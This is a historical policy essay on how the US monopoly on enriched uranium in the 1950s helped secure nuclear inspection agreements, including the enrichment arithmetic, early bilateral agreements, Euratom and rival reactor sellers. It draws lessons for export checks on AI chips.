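# The US enriched-uranium monopoly as leverage for nuclear safeguards, and what it suggests for AI chips

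## Enriched uranium, reactor choice and the bargain over inspection

From the mid-1950s the United States supplied other countries with enriched uranium, the fuel of most power reactors, and in return claimed the right to check what they did with it. These checks, called nuclear safeguards, are records, reports and inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to military use. One simple explanation for why sovereign governments let foreign inspectors in is that no other Western seller could supply the fuel. The United States now holds a strong position in AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. It could attach checks on the chips' location or use to their export, but Chinese and other supply is growing. How much the uranium case can teach about chips depends on how far the monopoly explains why governments accepted inspection, and so on who needed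 enriched uranium and what they could have used instead.

### Two ways to run a reactor

Mined uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are variants of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Almost all of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7% is uranium-235. A uranium-235 nucleus splits when a slow neutron strikes it, releasing a few fast neutrons. These must slow down by colliding with a surrounding material, called the moderator, before they can readily split more nuclei. If the moderator absorbs too many of them, the chain reaction dies out.

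Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that a reactor fuelled with it can afford to lose very few neutrons. In *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, the physicist Allan Krass (1983) names only two moderators that absorb few enough neutrons and can be made industrially in quantity at a bearable cost. These are very pure graphite and heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. If the uranium is enriched to about 3% uranium-235, ordinary water works as the moderator. This happened naturally some 1.7 billion years ago, when uranium in the ground still held slightly more than 3% uranium-235 and a chain reaction moderated by ordinary water started in a rich seam in what is now Gabon.

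Reactors therefore fall into two families. Light-water reactors use ordinary water as coolant and moderator and need enriched fuel, typically 3 to 5% uranium-235, according to the glossary of Centrus, a US enrichment company. Natural-uranium reactors use graphite or heavy water and can run on unenriched fuel.

Both enriched-uranium and natural-uranium reactors were on offer when Western Europe began to plan for nuclear power. In 1957 six governments were founding Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and had asked three experts how much nuclear electricity their countries could produce. In their report, *A Target for Euratom*, Armand, Etzel and Giordani (1957) judged only two reactor types ready for commercial use. One was the American water-cooled reactor, which used slightly enriched uranium and was originally developed for submarines. The other came from Britain and France, and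 Britain had chosen to use natural uranium. Canada had another design well into development and was also willing to sell natural uranium if Euratom guaranteed its peaceful use.

This choice of reactor decided whether a buyer needed an enricher. A light-water reactor needed enriched fuel for as long as it ran, while a graphite reactor needed only refined natural uranium, which was easier to get, though not freely available. *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study for the US Congress by its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), observed that reactor-ready uranium metal came only from highly industrialised countries, which controlled its sale. But many countries had their own ore, and refining it was far easier than building an enrichment plant. OTA thought that a well-trained metallurgist could set up a small mill in 12 to 18 months and produce 75 tons of metal, enough for a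 small reactor, in another year.

### What enrichment takes

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichers exploit their small difference in mass. In the 1950s the only practical method was gaseous diffusion. Operators turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it against a thin barrier with microscopic pores. Molecules in a gas at one temperature have the same average kinetic energy, so the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, move slightly faster and reach and pass through the pores more often. The gas on the far side was therefore a little richer in uranium-235.

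In gaseous diffusion, molecules containing uranium-235 move only slightly faster than those containing uranium-238. *Enrichment processes*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) chapter in Krass's book, gives the ratio of their average speeds as 1.0043. A working stage achieves less separation than that ratio would allow, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. Each stage compresses the enriched half of its gas and passes it up the line, while the depleted half goes back down to be processed again. SIPRI calculated that an ideal chain of stages, called a cascade, needs about 1,290 stages to reach 3% enrichment. For the 90% material used in weapons, *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, by the plant's superintendent, Jordan (1967), put the number at about 3,000.

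The barrier was the hard part. Its pores have to be narrower than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and its sheets can be only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. It must also survive for years under pressure in a gas that corrodes most common metals and reacts with any moisture that leaks in. When builders broke ground in September 1943 for K-25, the first diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, nobody had made a suitable barrier. By June 1944 they had finished over a third of the construction, at a cost of $281 million, and still had no suitable barrier. The plan called for 54 connected four-storey buildings in a U almost half a mile long, and in 1945 the plant employed 12,000 people.

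Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU, and buyers of enrichment pay by the same unit. The calculation begins with a balance. A plant takes in feed (mass F) and splits it into product (P) and a depleted remainder, the tails (W). No uranium disappears, and no uranium-235 either:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. A value function then weights each stream by how far its composition lies from an even mixture of the two isotopes:

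V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and the separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 3% from natural feed at 0.711%, with tails at 0.2%, requires F = (0.03 − 0.002) / (0.00711 − 0.002), or about 5.5 kg of feed, and leaves about 4.5 kg of tails. The value function is 3.268 for the product, 6.188 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore S = 3.268 + 4.479 × 6.188 − 5.479 × 4.869, or about 4.3 separative work units (SWU). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class note, gives roughly 4.4 SWU for the same case, slightly more than its own formula yields.

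A plant can use more uranium to do less enrichment work. If it leaves 0.3% in the tails, the same kilogram takes about 6.6 kg of feed but only 3.4 SWU. The formula also shows how close civilian fuel is to weapons material. A kilogram at 90% takes about 227 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 89 SWU from fuel already at 3%, because about three-fifths of the work goes into reaching 3%. Only a country with an enrichment plant could use that shortcut.

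A diffusion plant used between 2,300 and 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, by SIPRI's 1983 figures, because every stage must compress the gas again and then discard the heat. At that rate, producing the kilogram in the example takes 10,000 to 13,000 kilowatt-hours. SIPRI also estimated that a square metre of barrier yields about one SWU a year, so a plant the size of France's later one at Tricastin, with a capacity of over 10 million SWU a year, might contain about ten square kilometres of barrier.

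Centrifuges separate far more in each pass. A rotor spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall and the lighter ones slightly nearer the axis. A slow vertical circulation inside the rotor increases the difference along its length, and scoops at the two ends draw off the enriched and depleted streams. In SIPRI's model machine, the force at the wall is more than 250,000 times gravity, and 11 to 13 stages are enough to reach 3% enrichment. Each machine handles very little gas, so a plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year would need about 66,000 of them. But an owner can add them in modules as demand grows, and they use only 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Centrifuges were not an option for a buyer in 1955, because engineers did not solve the problem of bearings and vibration until the late 1950s, and centrifuge plants became commercial competitors later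 still.

### How far out of reach was a diffusion plant?

OTA thought only a handful of large, developed countries could build gaseous diffusion plants, and the scale of American spending supports this view. Between 1949 and the mid-1950s the United States spent $1.9 billion on three more plants at Oak Ridge and one each in Kentucky and Ohio. Jordan estimated that building the same plants to the wartime design would have cost nearly $6 billion. A newcomer would have had to buy or repeat the research that made this saving possible, and the United States kept the details of barriers and compressors secret.

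Six fairly rich countries did consider building a plant together. *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, Étienne Deschamps's history of the scheme, describes how France pressed its five partners from July 1955 to build it, partly to avoid depending on the Americans. The plant was expected to cost about 50 billion French francs, use huge amounts of electricity and take five to seven years to produce its first fuel. Meanwhile, Washington offered enriched uranium at less than half the price expected from the European plant, provided it could monitor how the uranium was used. By May 1957 only France still wanted to start building at once. Its own enrichment programme was at an early stage. A US policy paper published by the State Department mentions a reported 40-stage pilot plant that began operating in France that December, compared with 1,290 stages in SIPRI's calculation.

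Yet SIPRI also noted that every country that had set out to build a diffusion plant had succeeded. By 1983 these countries included the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The American monopoly therefore rested much more on the money and time needed to build a plant than on secret knowledge. The five partners could have had their own enriched uranium in the 1960s, but they were unwilling to pay more than twice the American price for it.

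The price gap may have threatened the whole case for light-water reactors. Jordan said in a 1967 talk that reactors using enriched fuel could not compete with coal and oil if separative work cost two or three times as much. He was speaking of American conditions, and he had a plant to promote. Electricity cost more in Europe (Armand and colleagues put the American cost at about two-thirds of the European), so a European utility could have afforded a higher fuel bill. Even so, relying on a European enrichment plant would have removed much of the advantage that made the American reactor attractive. The British or French reactor, which needed no enrichment, was probably a stronger alternative to inspected American fuel than a European enrichment plant.

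### What inspectors do

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The plant's operator records and reports how much nuclear material enters, how much leaves and how much remains inside. Inspectors then visit to compare these records with what they can count and measure. As in the enrichment calculation, what went in must equal what came out plus what is still there, and any gap needs to be explained.

Reactor fuel enriched to 3% cannot explode, because below about 10% enrichment, according to Krass, no mass of uranium metal is large enough. A country without an enrichment plant could not enrich the fuel further. Plutonium was the nearer danger, since any reactor that contains uranium-238 makes it and chemists can separate it from the used fuel. By OTA's figures, a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor produces about 250 kg of plutonium a year, and a bomb takes 5 to 10 kg. An American inspector at a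 foreign power station therefore had to track the fuel through the reactor and after it was removed. Many small research reactors, however, ran on uranium enriched to 90% or more. A paper from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, pointed out that such fuel could go straight into weapons, but still called for control at every stage of the fuel cycle.

Natural-uranium reactors make plutonium too. OTA described a simple 25-megawatt graphite reactor that would yield 9 to 10 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs. So a buyer who avoided American fuel, and therefore American inspection, was no further from a weapon.

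Hearings in the US Congress in 1957 and 1958 established that no procedure could prevent every diversion of nuclear material and that inspectors would probably discover one only some time after it had happened, according to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). As much as 2% of used reactor fuel was likely to go unaccounted for. For OTA's large reactor, that would be 5 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about one bomb, although plutonium from ordinary power stations makes poorer weapons material. Recipients therefore accepted inspections that were a real intrusion but could miss some diversion. This matters for judging the American achievement, because a country may agree more readily to a check that it does not expect to constrain it much.

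### The bargain as a formula

Inspection costs the recipient something. Foreign officials walk through its plants, its staff spend time on accounts and visits, its firms may worry about trade secrets, and its government gives up some freedom to start a weapons programme unobserved. How much of this will it put up with? At most, the amount by which the inspected fuel beats whatever it would do otherwise:

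**tolerated cost of inspection = value of inspected supply − value of next-best supply**

A recipient's next-best supply is its best option if it refuses the supplier's terms. This may be buying from another seller, building its own enrichment plant, using a reactor that runs on natural uranium, or going without nuclear power. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only show how the formula behaves.

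| Illustrative case | Value of inspected US fuel | Value of best uninspected option | Tolerated cost of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival seller | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival sells without inspection | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The rival demands the same inspection | 100 | 60 | 40 |

In the first case, the buyer's only alternative is worth 60, perhaps an expensive plant of its own, so it will accept any inspection whose burden is less than 40. If a rival offers uninspected fuel worth 90, that limit falls to 10. But if the rival insists on the same inspection, the buyer can't avoid it by changing sellers. The only uninspected option is again the one worth 60, so the limit returns to 40 even though the American monopoly is over.

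A rival may also demand some inspection, but less than the United States does. If the rival's fuel is worth 90 to the buyer and its inspection imposes a burden of 20, the buyer nets 70 and will accept a burden of up to 30 from the United States. If the rival's inspection imposes a burden of 30 or more, American leverage is unchanged, because the buyer does no better with the rival than with its old fallback of 60. The wider the gap between the two sellers' demands, the less leverage the United States has, though a small gap may not matter at all. Competition can even help the inspectors if both sellers hold to the same inspection terms and compete on price, because inspected fuel becomes a better deal and the buyer has more to lose by refusing it.

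The European episode fits this reasoning fairly well. The five partners preferred American fuel to that from a joint plant, which would have been more than twice the price and years away. France faced the same prices but preferred the plant. Deschamps notes that the six had different military ambitions, and that the plant would have served any civil or military programme. A government that wants to keep open the option of a bomb objects more to inspection and places more value on uninspected supply, so it can reject an offer that its neighbour accepts. The episode doesn't prove the reasoning, however, because the five also feared the political trouble that a European source of bomb material might cause, and that would have counted against the plant whatever its price.

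The supplier's leverage is greatest after a country has bought a light-water reactor. Before ordering, the country can still choose a design that runs on natural uranium. Afterwards, if it refuses the supplier's fuel, it must find another enricher or leave an expensive plant idle. A careful buyer would foresee this, and might choose a natural-uranium graphite reactor or help pay for a new enrichment plant for that reason alone.

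The formula also leaves out how much of a burden inspection actually is, because it gives only the most that a recipient would bear. Where a government wants its neighbours inspected and accepts the same for itself, the burden may be close to zero, and it may welcome inspectors whom no supplier could have forced on it. Inspection could therefore have outlived the American monopoly either because the new sellers asked for the same terms or because recipients had come to want it for their own reasons. More sellers need not mean less inspection under the formula. A new seller weakens the leverage only if it asks for less, so the terms that Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union attached to their offers matter at least as much as when each entered the market.

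## Inspection in the first US fuel agreements, 1954–1958

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use. American law did not yet allow even a modest version of this, because Congress had written the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to keep nuclear material and know-how at home. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 so that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that owned the enrichment plants, could supply nuclear material to any friendly country that signed an "agreement for cooperation" with the United States.

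The 1954 Act also fixed what the other government had to promise. The agreement with Israel, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), sets out these guaranties in a separate article. Israel guaranteed that it would maintain the agreement's safeguards, use nothing it received for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and pass nothing on to others without the AEC's consent. The president had to approve each agreement, and Congress then had thirty days to examine it. Because the Act required the guaranties, American negotiators could not drop them, but they had a good deal of freedom over how much inspection to require.

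### Why six kilograms

Most of the early agreements covered research reactors, small machines that produce neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, and no electricity. The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, wanted the AEC to offer only uranium that was not of "weapons quality", but nobody had officially decided what that meant. Staff proposed an answer in a 1954 draft, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They treated uranium enriched to 10% or less as safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20%, they wanted to limit the total that any one country held, using a rough formula for the least uranium that could produce a one-kiloton explosion:

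M = 2 / C^1.7

where M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction of it that is uranium-235. For fully enriched uranium this gives 2 kg, and for 20% uranium it gives 31 kg. Even with 31 kg, the staff thought, making such a weapon would take "the utmost ingenuity".

They could have been stricter and set the limit at 10%, but this would have made the reactors much less practical. American research reactors mostly ran on uranium enriched to 93%. Switching to 20% meant loading only 20 to 25% more uranium-235, whereas switching to 10% might mean loading two or three times as much and building a more powerful, more expensive reactor to get the same supply of neutrons.

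Under its agreement of July 1955, Israel could hold up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%. That comes to 30 kg of uranium, just under the 31 kg in the staff's formula, which is very probably where the figure came from. The Dutch agreement, in the Tractatenblad (1955), the Netherlands' treaty series, contains the same clause with only the country's name changed. Six kilograms was also enough for any of the main designs that the AEC staff had considered:

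| Research reactor | Power | Uranium-235 in the core | Cost without buildings, site or fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boiler (10% fuel) | 300 kW | 1.5 kg | $0.3 million |
| Swimming pool (20% fuel) | 1,000 kW | 3.0 kg | $0.5 million |
| Heavy water (20% fuel) | 1,000 kW | 1.4 kg | $2 million |
| Materials testing (20% fuel) | 30,000 kW | 5.75 kg | $6 million |

The standard clause allowed extra fuel while used elements were cooling or in transit. In a joint progress report, the State Department and AEC (1957) estimated that such provisions tripled the amounts written into the agreements. A country could therefore hold more than the formula's limit for a time, but much of the uranium would be in used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive and needs chemical treatment before anyone can make a weapon from it.

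### The rights that came with the fuel

The AEC leased this fuel to Israel. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, Israel had to return every used fuel element with its form and content unaltered, so it could not extract the plutonium. It also had to return whatever fuel remained when the agreement expired in July 1960. Israel had to keep records of the reactor's power levels and how much fuel the reactor burned, and report on them every year. At the AEC's request, it had to let the commission's representatives observe the leased material and the reactor's performance "from time to time".

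A physicist can calculate from a reactor's power and running time how much uranium-235 it has consumed and how much plutonium it has made. When the used fuel comes back, chemists can measure its contents and compare them with the calculation. The United States could therefore do much of an inspector's work by analyzing the returned fuel, and visits mattered mainly as a check on what happened between delivery and return.

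The American rights, however, covered only the leased uranium and the reactor that used it. A government could run a second reactor with material from elsewhere, and the US would have no right to inspect it. Israel's agreement also named no penalty for a breach. The obvious sanctions were for the AEC to refuse replacement fuel or to refuse to renew the agreement in 1960.

Power reactors needed larger amounts. The agreements with Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands allowed up to 500 kg of uranium-235 over ten years. American policy required the recipient to accept accounting and inspection, and to send used fuel for chemical processing to American plants or to other plants under acceptable international arrangements. By early 1957 the State Department and AEC thought that guarding the plutonium made in foreign reactors was at least as important as guarding the uranium they had supplied.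 Control over reprocessing was their strongest protection, since a country that never separates its plutonium can't make a bomb from it.

### Quantities and prices

In 1954 the AEC staff asked for 100 kg of uranium-235, enough to start between three and fifty research facilities, and expected no significant loss to the weapons programme. By early 1957 the president had set aside 20,000 kg for use abroad. The government had already committed or conditionally pledged about 11,200 kg of this, including 5,000 kg for the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's speech. Another 4,000 kg would be held in American factories while they made it into fuel.

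In August 1955 the AEC announced a price of $25 per gram of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20%. In November 1956 Eisenhower approved new terms that cut this to about $16, with proportionately lower charges for less enriched material. The buyer paid separately to have the uranium converted and made into fuel, but got credit for any uranium-235 recovered from the used fuel. The United States would also commit in its agreements to supply fuel for roughly the economic life of a reactor, so that a utility could borrow against a plant without worrying that its fuel might run out.

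The price cut hardly mattered to a research laboratory. Under a lease reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1956), Japan received about 10 kg of uranium containing 2 kg of uranium-235. The cut reduced the value of that uranium from $50,000 to $32,000, while the cheapest reactor in the table cost $300,000. But an electricity company would buy fuel for decades and compare it with coal or with a British reactor, so a 36% cut could change its choice.

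The United States also promised to buy back plutonium produced with its fuel, at $12 per gram, and to use it only for peaceful purposes. At that price, the 250 kg that OTA's large reactor makes in a year would have been worth $3 million. A company with no use for plutonium therefore had a financial reason to hand it over, even without inspections.

Washington charged foreign buyers on the same basis as American ones, as far as it could, and used its low costs to make the inspected fuel more attractive. This does not look like a monopolist charging as much as it can. A lower price makes buyers tolerate more inspection, but a low-priced seller would have that leverage even if it had competitors.

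### The monopoly explanation, premise by premise

Fully stated, the claim that monopoly explains the acceptance of inspection rests on four premises:

- Recipients wanted reactors.
- Those reactors needed enriched fuel.
- Only the United States would sell it to them.
- Inspection cost them less than going without.

If all four hold, a self-interested government will sign. Most of the surviving testimony comes from American officials who were reporting on their own programme and had some reason to make it look successful. Their reports are still useful, especially where the officials admit problems.

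**Demand for reactors** was real but uneven. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 agreements. American manufacturers had sold sixteen research reactors abroad, and a Milan electricity company had placed a conditional order for a power reactor of at least 130,000 kilowatts. Euratom's planners aimed for 15 million kilowatts by the end of 1967 and told the Americans that US industry was essential to the plan. Elsewhere, some of the enthusiasm came from American salesmanship. At a 1955 National Security Council meeting, Robert Cutler, who was presenting the policy, called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap nuclear power to countries that could not yet use it. Two years later the State Department and AEC conceded that many developing countries had at first expected an immediate route to a richer life, and that help for them now centred on training and research.

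Only twelve countries had ordered research reactors by then. Many of the other signatories had promised to accept inspection of reactors they had not ordered and might never build. Such promises were easy to make, so the United States had obtained less inspection than the number of agreements suggests.

**The reactors Americans were selling needed enriched fuel**, but not all reactors did. For research, the AEC staff preferred enriched fuel because it gave a strong supply of neutrons from a small, low-powered and therefore cheap machine. Natural-uranium designs would also work but cost more. By February 1955 the United States had itself helped India towards the natural-uranium alternative by selling it heavy water.

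For power reactors, too, the reason to use enriched uranium was cost. Foreign interest in natural uranium was strong enough that the AEC invited American firms in January 1957 to propose a heavy-water power reactor that could run on it, and hired DuPont to work on the technology. No firm had made an acceptable offer by the time of the 1958 progress report circulated with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. The AEC had also studied gas-cooled graphite reactors, the type Britain was building, and concluded that even these would be significantly cheaper to run on slightly enriched fuel. Buyers who feared dependence on the United States could still reasonably pay more to use natural uranium.

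**The lack of another seller** is the best supported of the four, at least for large amounts of enriched fuel. In 1957 the State Department and AEC saw no strong Soviet challenge. Moscow was offering only isotopes and training outside the communist bloc, except in Yugoslavia and Egypt. But Britain and Canada were already working out their own terms for selling reactors and natural uranium.

Yet American officials treated the monopoly as a commercial handicap. In the report that Lay circulated, they worried that other countries might hesitate to commit to reactors whose fuel came only from the United States. They credited the new supply and price policies with making buyers more willing. They were also developing ways to reuse plutonium as fuel, so that a foreign reactor might need only one load of enriched uranium and could then run on natural uranium mixed with its own plutonium. A buyer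 with such a reactor would be much harder to threaten with a fuel cut-off. To sell reactors, the United States had to make customers less afraid of depending on it for fuel, even though its leverage came from that dependence.

The hardest premise to test is that governments found inspection less burdensome than going without US fuel. Their signing the agreements proves only that they found the whole package worthwhile, and it would be circular to use their signatures as evidence that the monopoly made them accept inspection. They also did not yet know what inspection would be like. By February 1957 the United States had carried out no inspections under its agreements and had not shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country. By mid-1958 Atomic Energy Commission teams had inspected the start-up and first operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty,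 though officials still thought inspection might become a serious political problem.

India is the clearest sign that the premise could fail. The State Department and AEC reported that India seemed determined to avoid safeguards, and that India and, to a lesser degree, Japan were reluctant to depend on the United States. They thought both were planning domestic or uncontrolled sources of nuclear material. Japan took American fuel and the conditions attached to it. India prepared to manage without the fuel, though it later accepted it for its Tarapur power station. Both countries faced the same monopoly, so their choices must have differed because of how much each disliked inspection and how highly it rated its alternatives.

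### Other reasons to accept

A monopoly affects only one part of the formula by lowering the value of a buyer's next-best supply. A government might also sign the same agreement because the supplier adds something to the inspected offer, or because inspection is only a small burden.

American grants made the offer more attractive. The United States ran a grant programme for foreign research reactors and by 1958 was developing a similar one for equipment. Grants could easily explain why a university in a poor country accepted occasional visits from the AEC, but they can't explain the agreements on power reactors, because the United States had budgeted no grants for these and nobody had asked the government's Export-Import Bank for a loan to build one. At the 1955 council meeting, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that Belgium, Britain and Canada would build theirs with their own money.

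Training and technical knowledge reached more countries than reactors did. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) promised friendly countries a reactor school at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago and extra courses at Oak Ridge. By February 1957, the reactor school had graduated 116 students from 34 foreign countries, nearly three times as many countries as had ordered a reactor. Strauss also spoke of sending interested countries 200 linear feet of books. This help surely made governments more willing to work with Washington, but much of it arrived before there was any fuel to inspect, and the United States could not take back the training or the books once it had provided them.

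Reactor know-how had been a stronger bargaining tool while it was secret. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on new rules for releasing nuclear information, and the AEC expected to publish everything essential to designing, building and running a civilian power reactor. After that, a foreign company could obtain the knowledge without promising anything. Enriched uranium was now the main thing the American government still controlled, since the law forbade private firms to distribute it. Declassification therefore makes it more likely that countries signing agreements after 1956 accepted inspection to get the fuel.

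Alliance ties are a less convincing general explanation for why countries accepted inspection. They did affect how the United States treated its partners. Eisenhower wanted to move fast with Turkey because it was a strong ally that needed power, and Belgium received a slightly larger allowance of highly enriched uranium than others. But Austria, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland also agreed to the research-reactor terms, and none of them belonged to NATO. Trust may have made allies less reluctant to admit American visitors, though countries outside the alliance admitted them too.

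The small burden of inspection is a much stronger rival explanation. At a research reactor, a government had to keep an operating log, write one report a year and receive an occasional visitor, and it had little to hide. By the AEC staff's figures, the largest reactor in the table would make about 0.6 grams of plutonium a day on 20% fuel, so it would need more than twenty years to make the 5 kg that OTA gave as the minimum for a bomb. The fresh fuel was barely usable in a weapon, and the AEC would take back the used fuel. Inspection therefore prevented very little that such a reactor could have done for a weapons programme.

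This makes the research agreements poor evidence for the monopoly explanation. Suppose inspecting a small reactor imposes a burden of 2 in the invented units used earlier. A buyer with no other seller would tolerate up to 40, and a buyer with a good uninspected alternative would tolerate up to 10, so both would accept. The agreements would look the same whether or not the United States had a rival. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) similarly argues that governments widely accepted international safeguards because they were less rigorous than the controls planners had wanted in the 1940s, and that this also left them too weak to reassure everyone.

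Governments may also have wanted inspection for their own security. In October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved the IAEA's statute, which included safeguards (Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The State Department and AEC took the vote as a sign that more countries understood the danger of diversion. But the safeguards applied mainly to individual plants or supplies of fuel, so a government could vote for the statute and decide later whether to accept safeguards itself. After the second Geneva conference on atomic energy, in 1958, the State Department noted that a number of states now seemed unwilling to do so.

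A wish for assurance is an even weaker reason for accepting American inspectors in particular, because they reported to Washington and not to the recipient's neighbours. Israel would not learn what other countries were doing with their reactors by opening its own to the AEC. It could take some comfort from other buyers having signed the same standard agreement, but only if it trusted the Americans to find any cheating and act on it.

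The United States was in a hurry to make agreements and did not hold fuel back until buyers accepted its terms. In the 1955 discussion, Secretary of State Dulles said that giving up the programme would be disastrous for foreign policy, and that the country would be in a serious position if its promises proved a bluff. The official aims also included keeping the American lead, drawing friendly countries closer together, forestalling the Soviet Union and securing access to foreign uranium. A supplier with so many reasons to reach a deal can't easily walk away from one, even if the buyer has no other supplier.

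### Euratom inspects itself

The 1958 agreement with Euratom shows this weakness most clearly. The six member countries wanted a million kilowatts of American-type reactors by 1963 and had no other large source of enriched fuel, yet they won the right to inspect themselves. According to the progress report that Lay circulated while the two sides were completing the negotiations, Euratom would give all the guarantees that the 1954 Act required but run the inspection system itself, on principles that both sides accepted. The United States would help set up the system and consult regularly on how it was working. It could verify that the system was effective, using scientific methods approved by both sides, and could end the programme if Euratom broke the agreed principles. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's director general, thought his agency should run the safeguards, but American officials judged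 this politically impossible for the time being. They expected complaints from countries with different terms, and justified the exception by the six countries' ties to NATO and by American support for European unity.

A monopoly on enriched fuel was therefore not enough to put American inspectors in charge. One reason is that the Europeans could still choose British or French reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Americans also needed the deal. No country had announced a new export sale of a power reactor in the first half of 1958, and the United States had only one completed prototype power station to show customers. American engineers expected to need several generations of plants before nuclear power could compete at home. In Europe, where electricity cost more, a plant could cover its costs sooner, and European utilities would bear much of the cost of developing American designs.

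The more a supplier would lose if talks failed, the more likely it is to settle for less inspection than the buyer would tolerate. In 1958 the United States stood to lose its best export market and a project it valued for political reasons. It still obtained a say in the rules, a way to check that they were working and the right to end the programme. It may also have given up less than it seems. In *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, the historian Gunnar Skogmar argues that Euratom began as a compromise between American, French and German aims but became in the long run mainly a way to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons. If European inspectors could do that, Washington had less need to send its own.

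## Rival sellers and the search for common terms, 1955–1965

The American monopoly covered enriched uranium but not reactors. A government that disliked American terms could look for a reactor that ran on natural uranium, and by the late 1950s Britain, France and Canada were all offering one or preparing to. The buyer could get natural uranium from several countries, including Canada and South Africa, or mine its own.

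### Reactors that needed no enriched fuel

Britain was the strongest rival. It was building more nuclear power stations at home than any other country, all gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, and its manufacturers wanted to export the design. In June 1958 a British consortium agreed to work with the Italian company Agip Nucleare on a 200-megawatt station in Italy. Another contracted to build a 150-megawatt station in Japan, the country's first full-scale nuclear power station. As of mid-1959 these were Britain's only foreign sales of power stations, according to the 1959 progress report that Lay circulated.

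American firms did better, signing five contracts or letters of intent for power reactors abroad in the year to June 1959, some of them for small demonstration plants. The most direct contest came in Italy, where the electricity group SENN compared proposals from American, British, French and Canadian manufacturers and chose an American one. American officials thought that the gas-cooled reactor had limited commercial potential and that Washington's incentives were making it still harder to sell. The incentives included deferred payment for fuel and, for Euratom, guarantees on the fuel's cost and life. The British complained that these terms put them at an unfair disadvantage and urged the Americans to avoid a subsidy race.

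Britain and the United States competed on price and finance rather than inspection. Britain's draft agreements with West Germany and Japan contained safeguards comparable to the American ones. A Japanese utility that chose the British reactor therefore avoided depending on American fuel but was still subject to inspection.

The French and Canadian designs were less advanced. France's first full-scale power reactor, of 63 megawatts, was due to start up in late 1959 or early 1960. Canada expected to finish a 20-megawatt demonstration plant in 1961 and a 200-megawatt one by 1964. Even so, interest in doing without enrichment extended well beyond these countries, and Sweden and Euratom sent representatives to an American study of heavy-water reactors. Canadian reactors would come too late for a utility that needed electricity soon, but they were still an option for a government planning several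 decades ahead.

India was one such government. It planned to have a million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1966, from reactors fuelled with its own natural uranium. Its second research reactor, later known as CIRUS, followed the Canadian NRX design, which used natural uranium and heavy water. Canada helped to build the reactor and supplied it without safeguards, on India's promise to use it peacefully. The United States provided the heavy water.

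This was a significant exception. The Canadian Government's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958) put the plutonium output of NRX at 9 kg a year and assumed that a weapon needed 10 kg, so a reactor of this type could make nearly enough for one weapon every year. Canada's standard safeguards clause would not have covered a Canadian-designed reactor burning Indian uranium, because it applied only to uranium and thorium that Canada supplied and to materials derived from them. Canadian officials saw no urgency in extending the clause because they thought it would be several years before Canada could export reactors, although Canadian engineers were then helping India to finish one.

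### What inspection cost a seller

Canada wanted safeguards on its uranium and told prospective government buyers that sales contracts would require them. In the spring of 1957 it resumed talks with France about a sale. The French were willing to accept Canadian control if Canada charged them less than the going price for uranium without safeguards. Canada refused those terms.

The French demand follows from simple arithmetic. If a buyer can get the same material elsewhere without inspection, it will accept inspected material only when

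**price with inspection ≤ price without inspection − cost of inspection to the buyer**

Suppose uninspected uranium sells for $100 and a buyer would pay $10 to avoid inspectors. The buyer will pay no more than $90 for inspected uranium. A seller that requires inspection must therefore cut its price by $10 or lose the customer, so the seller bears the cost of the requirement. France could not cite an uninspected price for enriched uranium in 1957, because nobody was selling it without inspection.

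France was an extreme case. It was preparing to build nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1960, so it had more reason than most buyers to object to controls. A country with no military plans might have asked for a much smaller discount or none. But the incident shows that a rich government buying an ordinary raw material treated inspection as a defect that should lower the price.

By 1959 the world's mines were also producing more uranium than customers wanted, and American officials warned that the surplus made it increasingly difficult to agree on safeguards on uranium. A mining country with unsold uranium stood to lose a great deal of business by insisting on a condition that its competitors did not impose.

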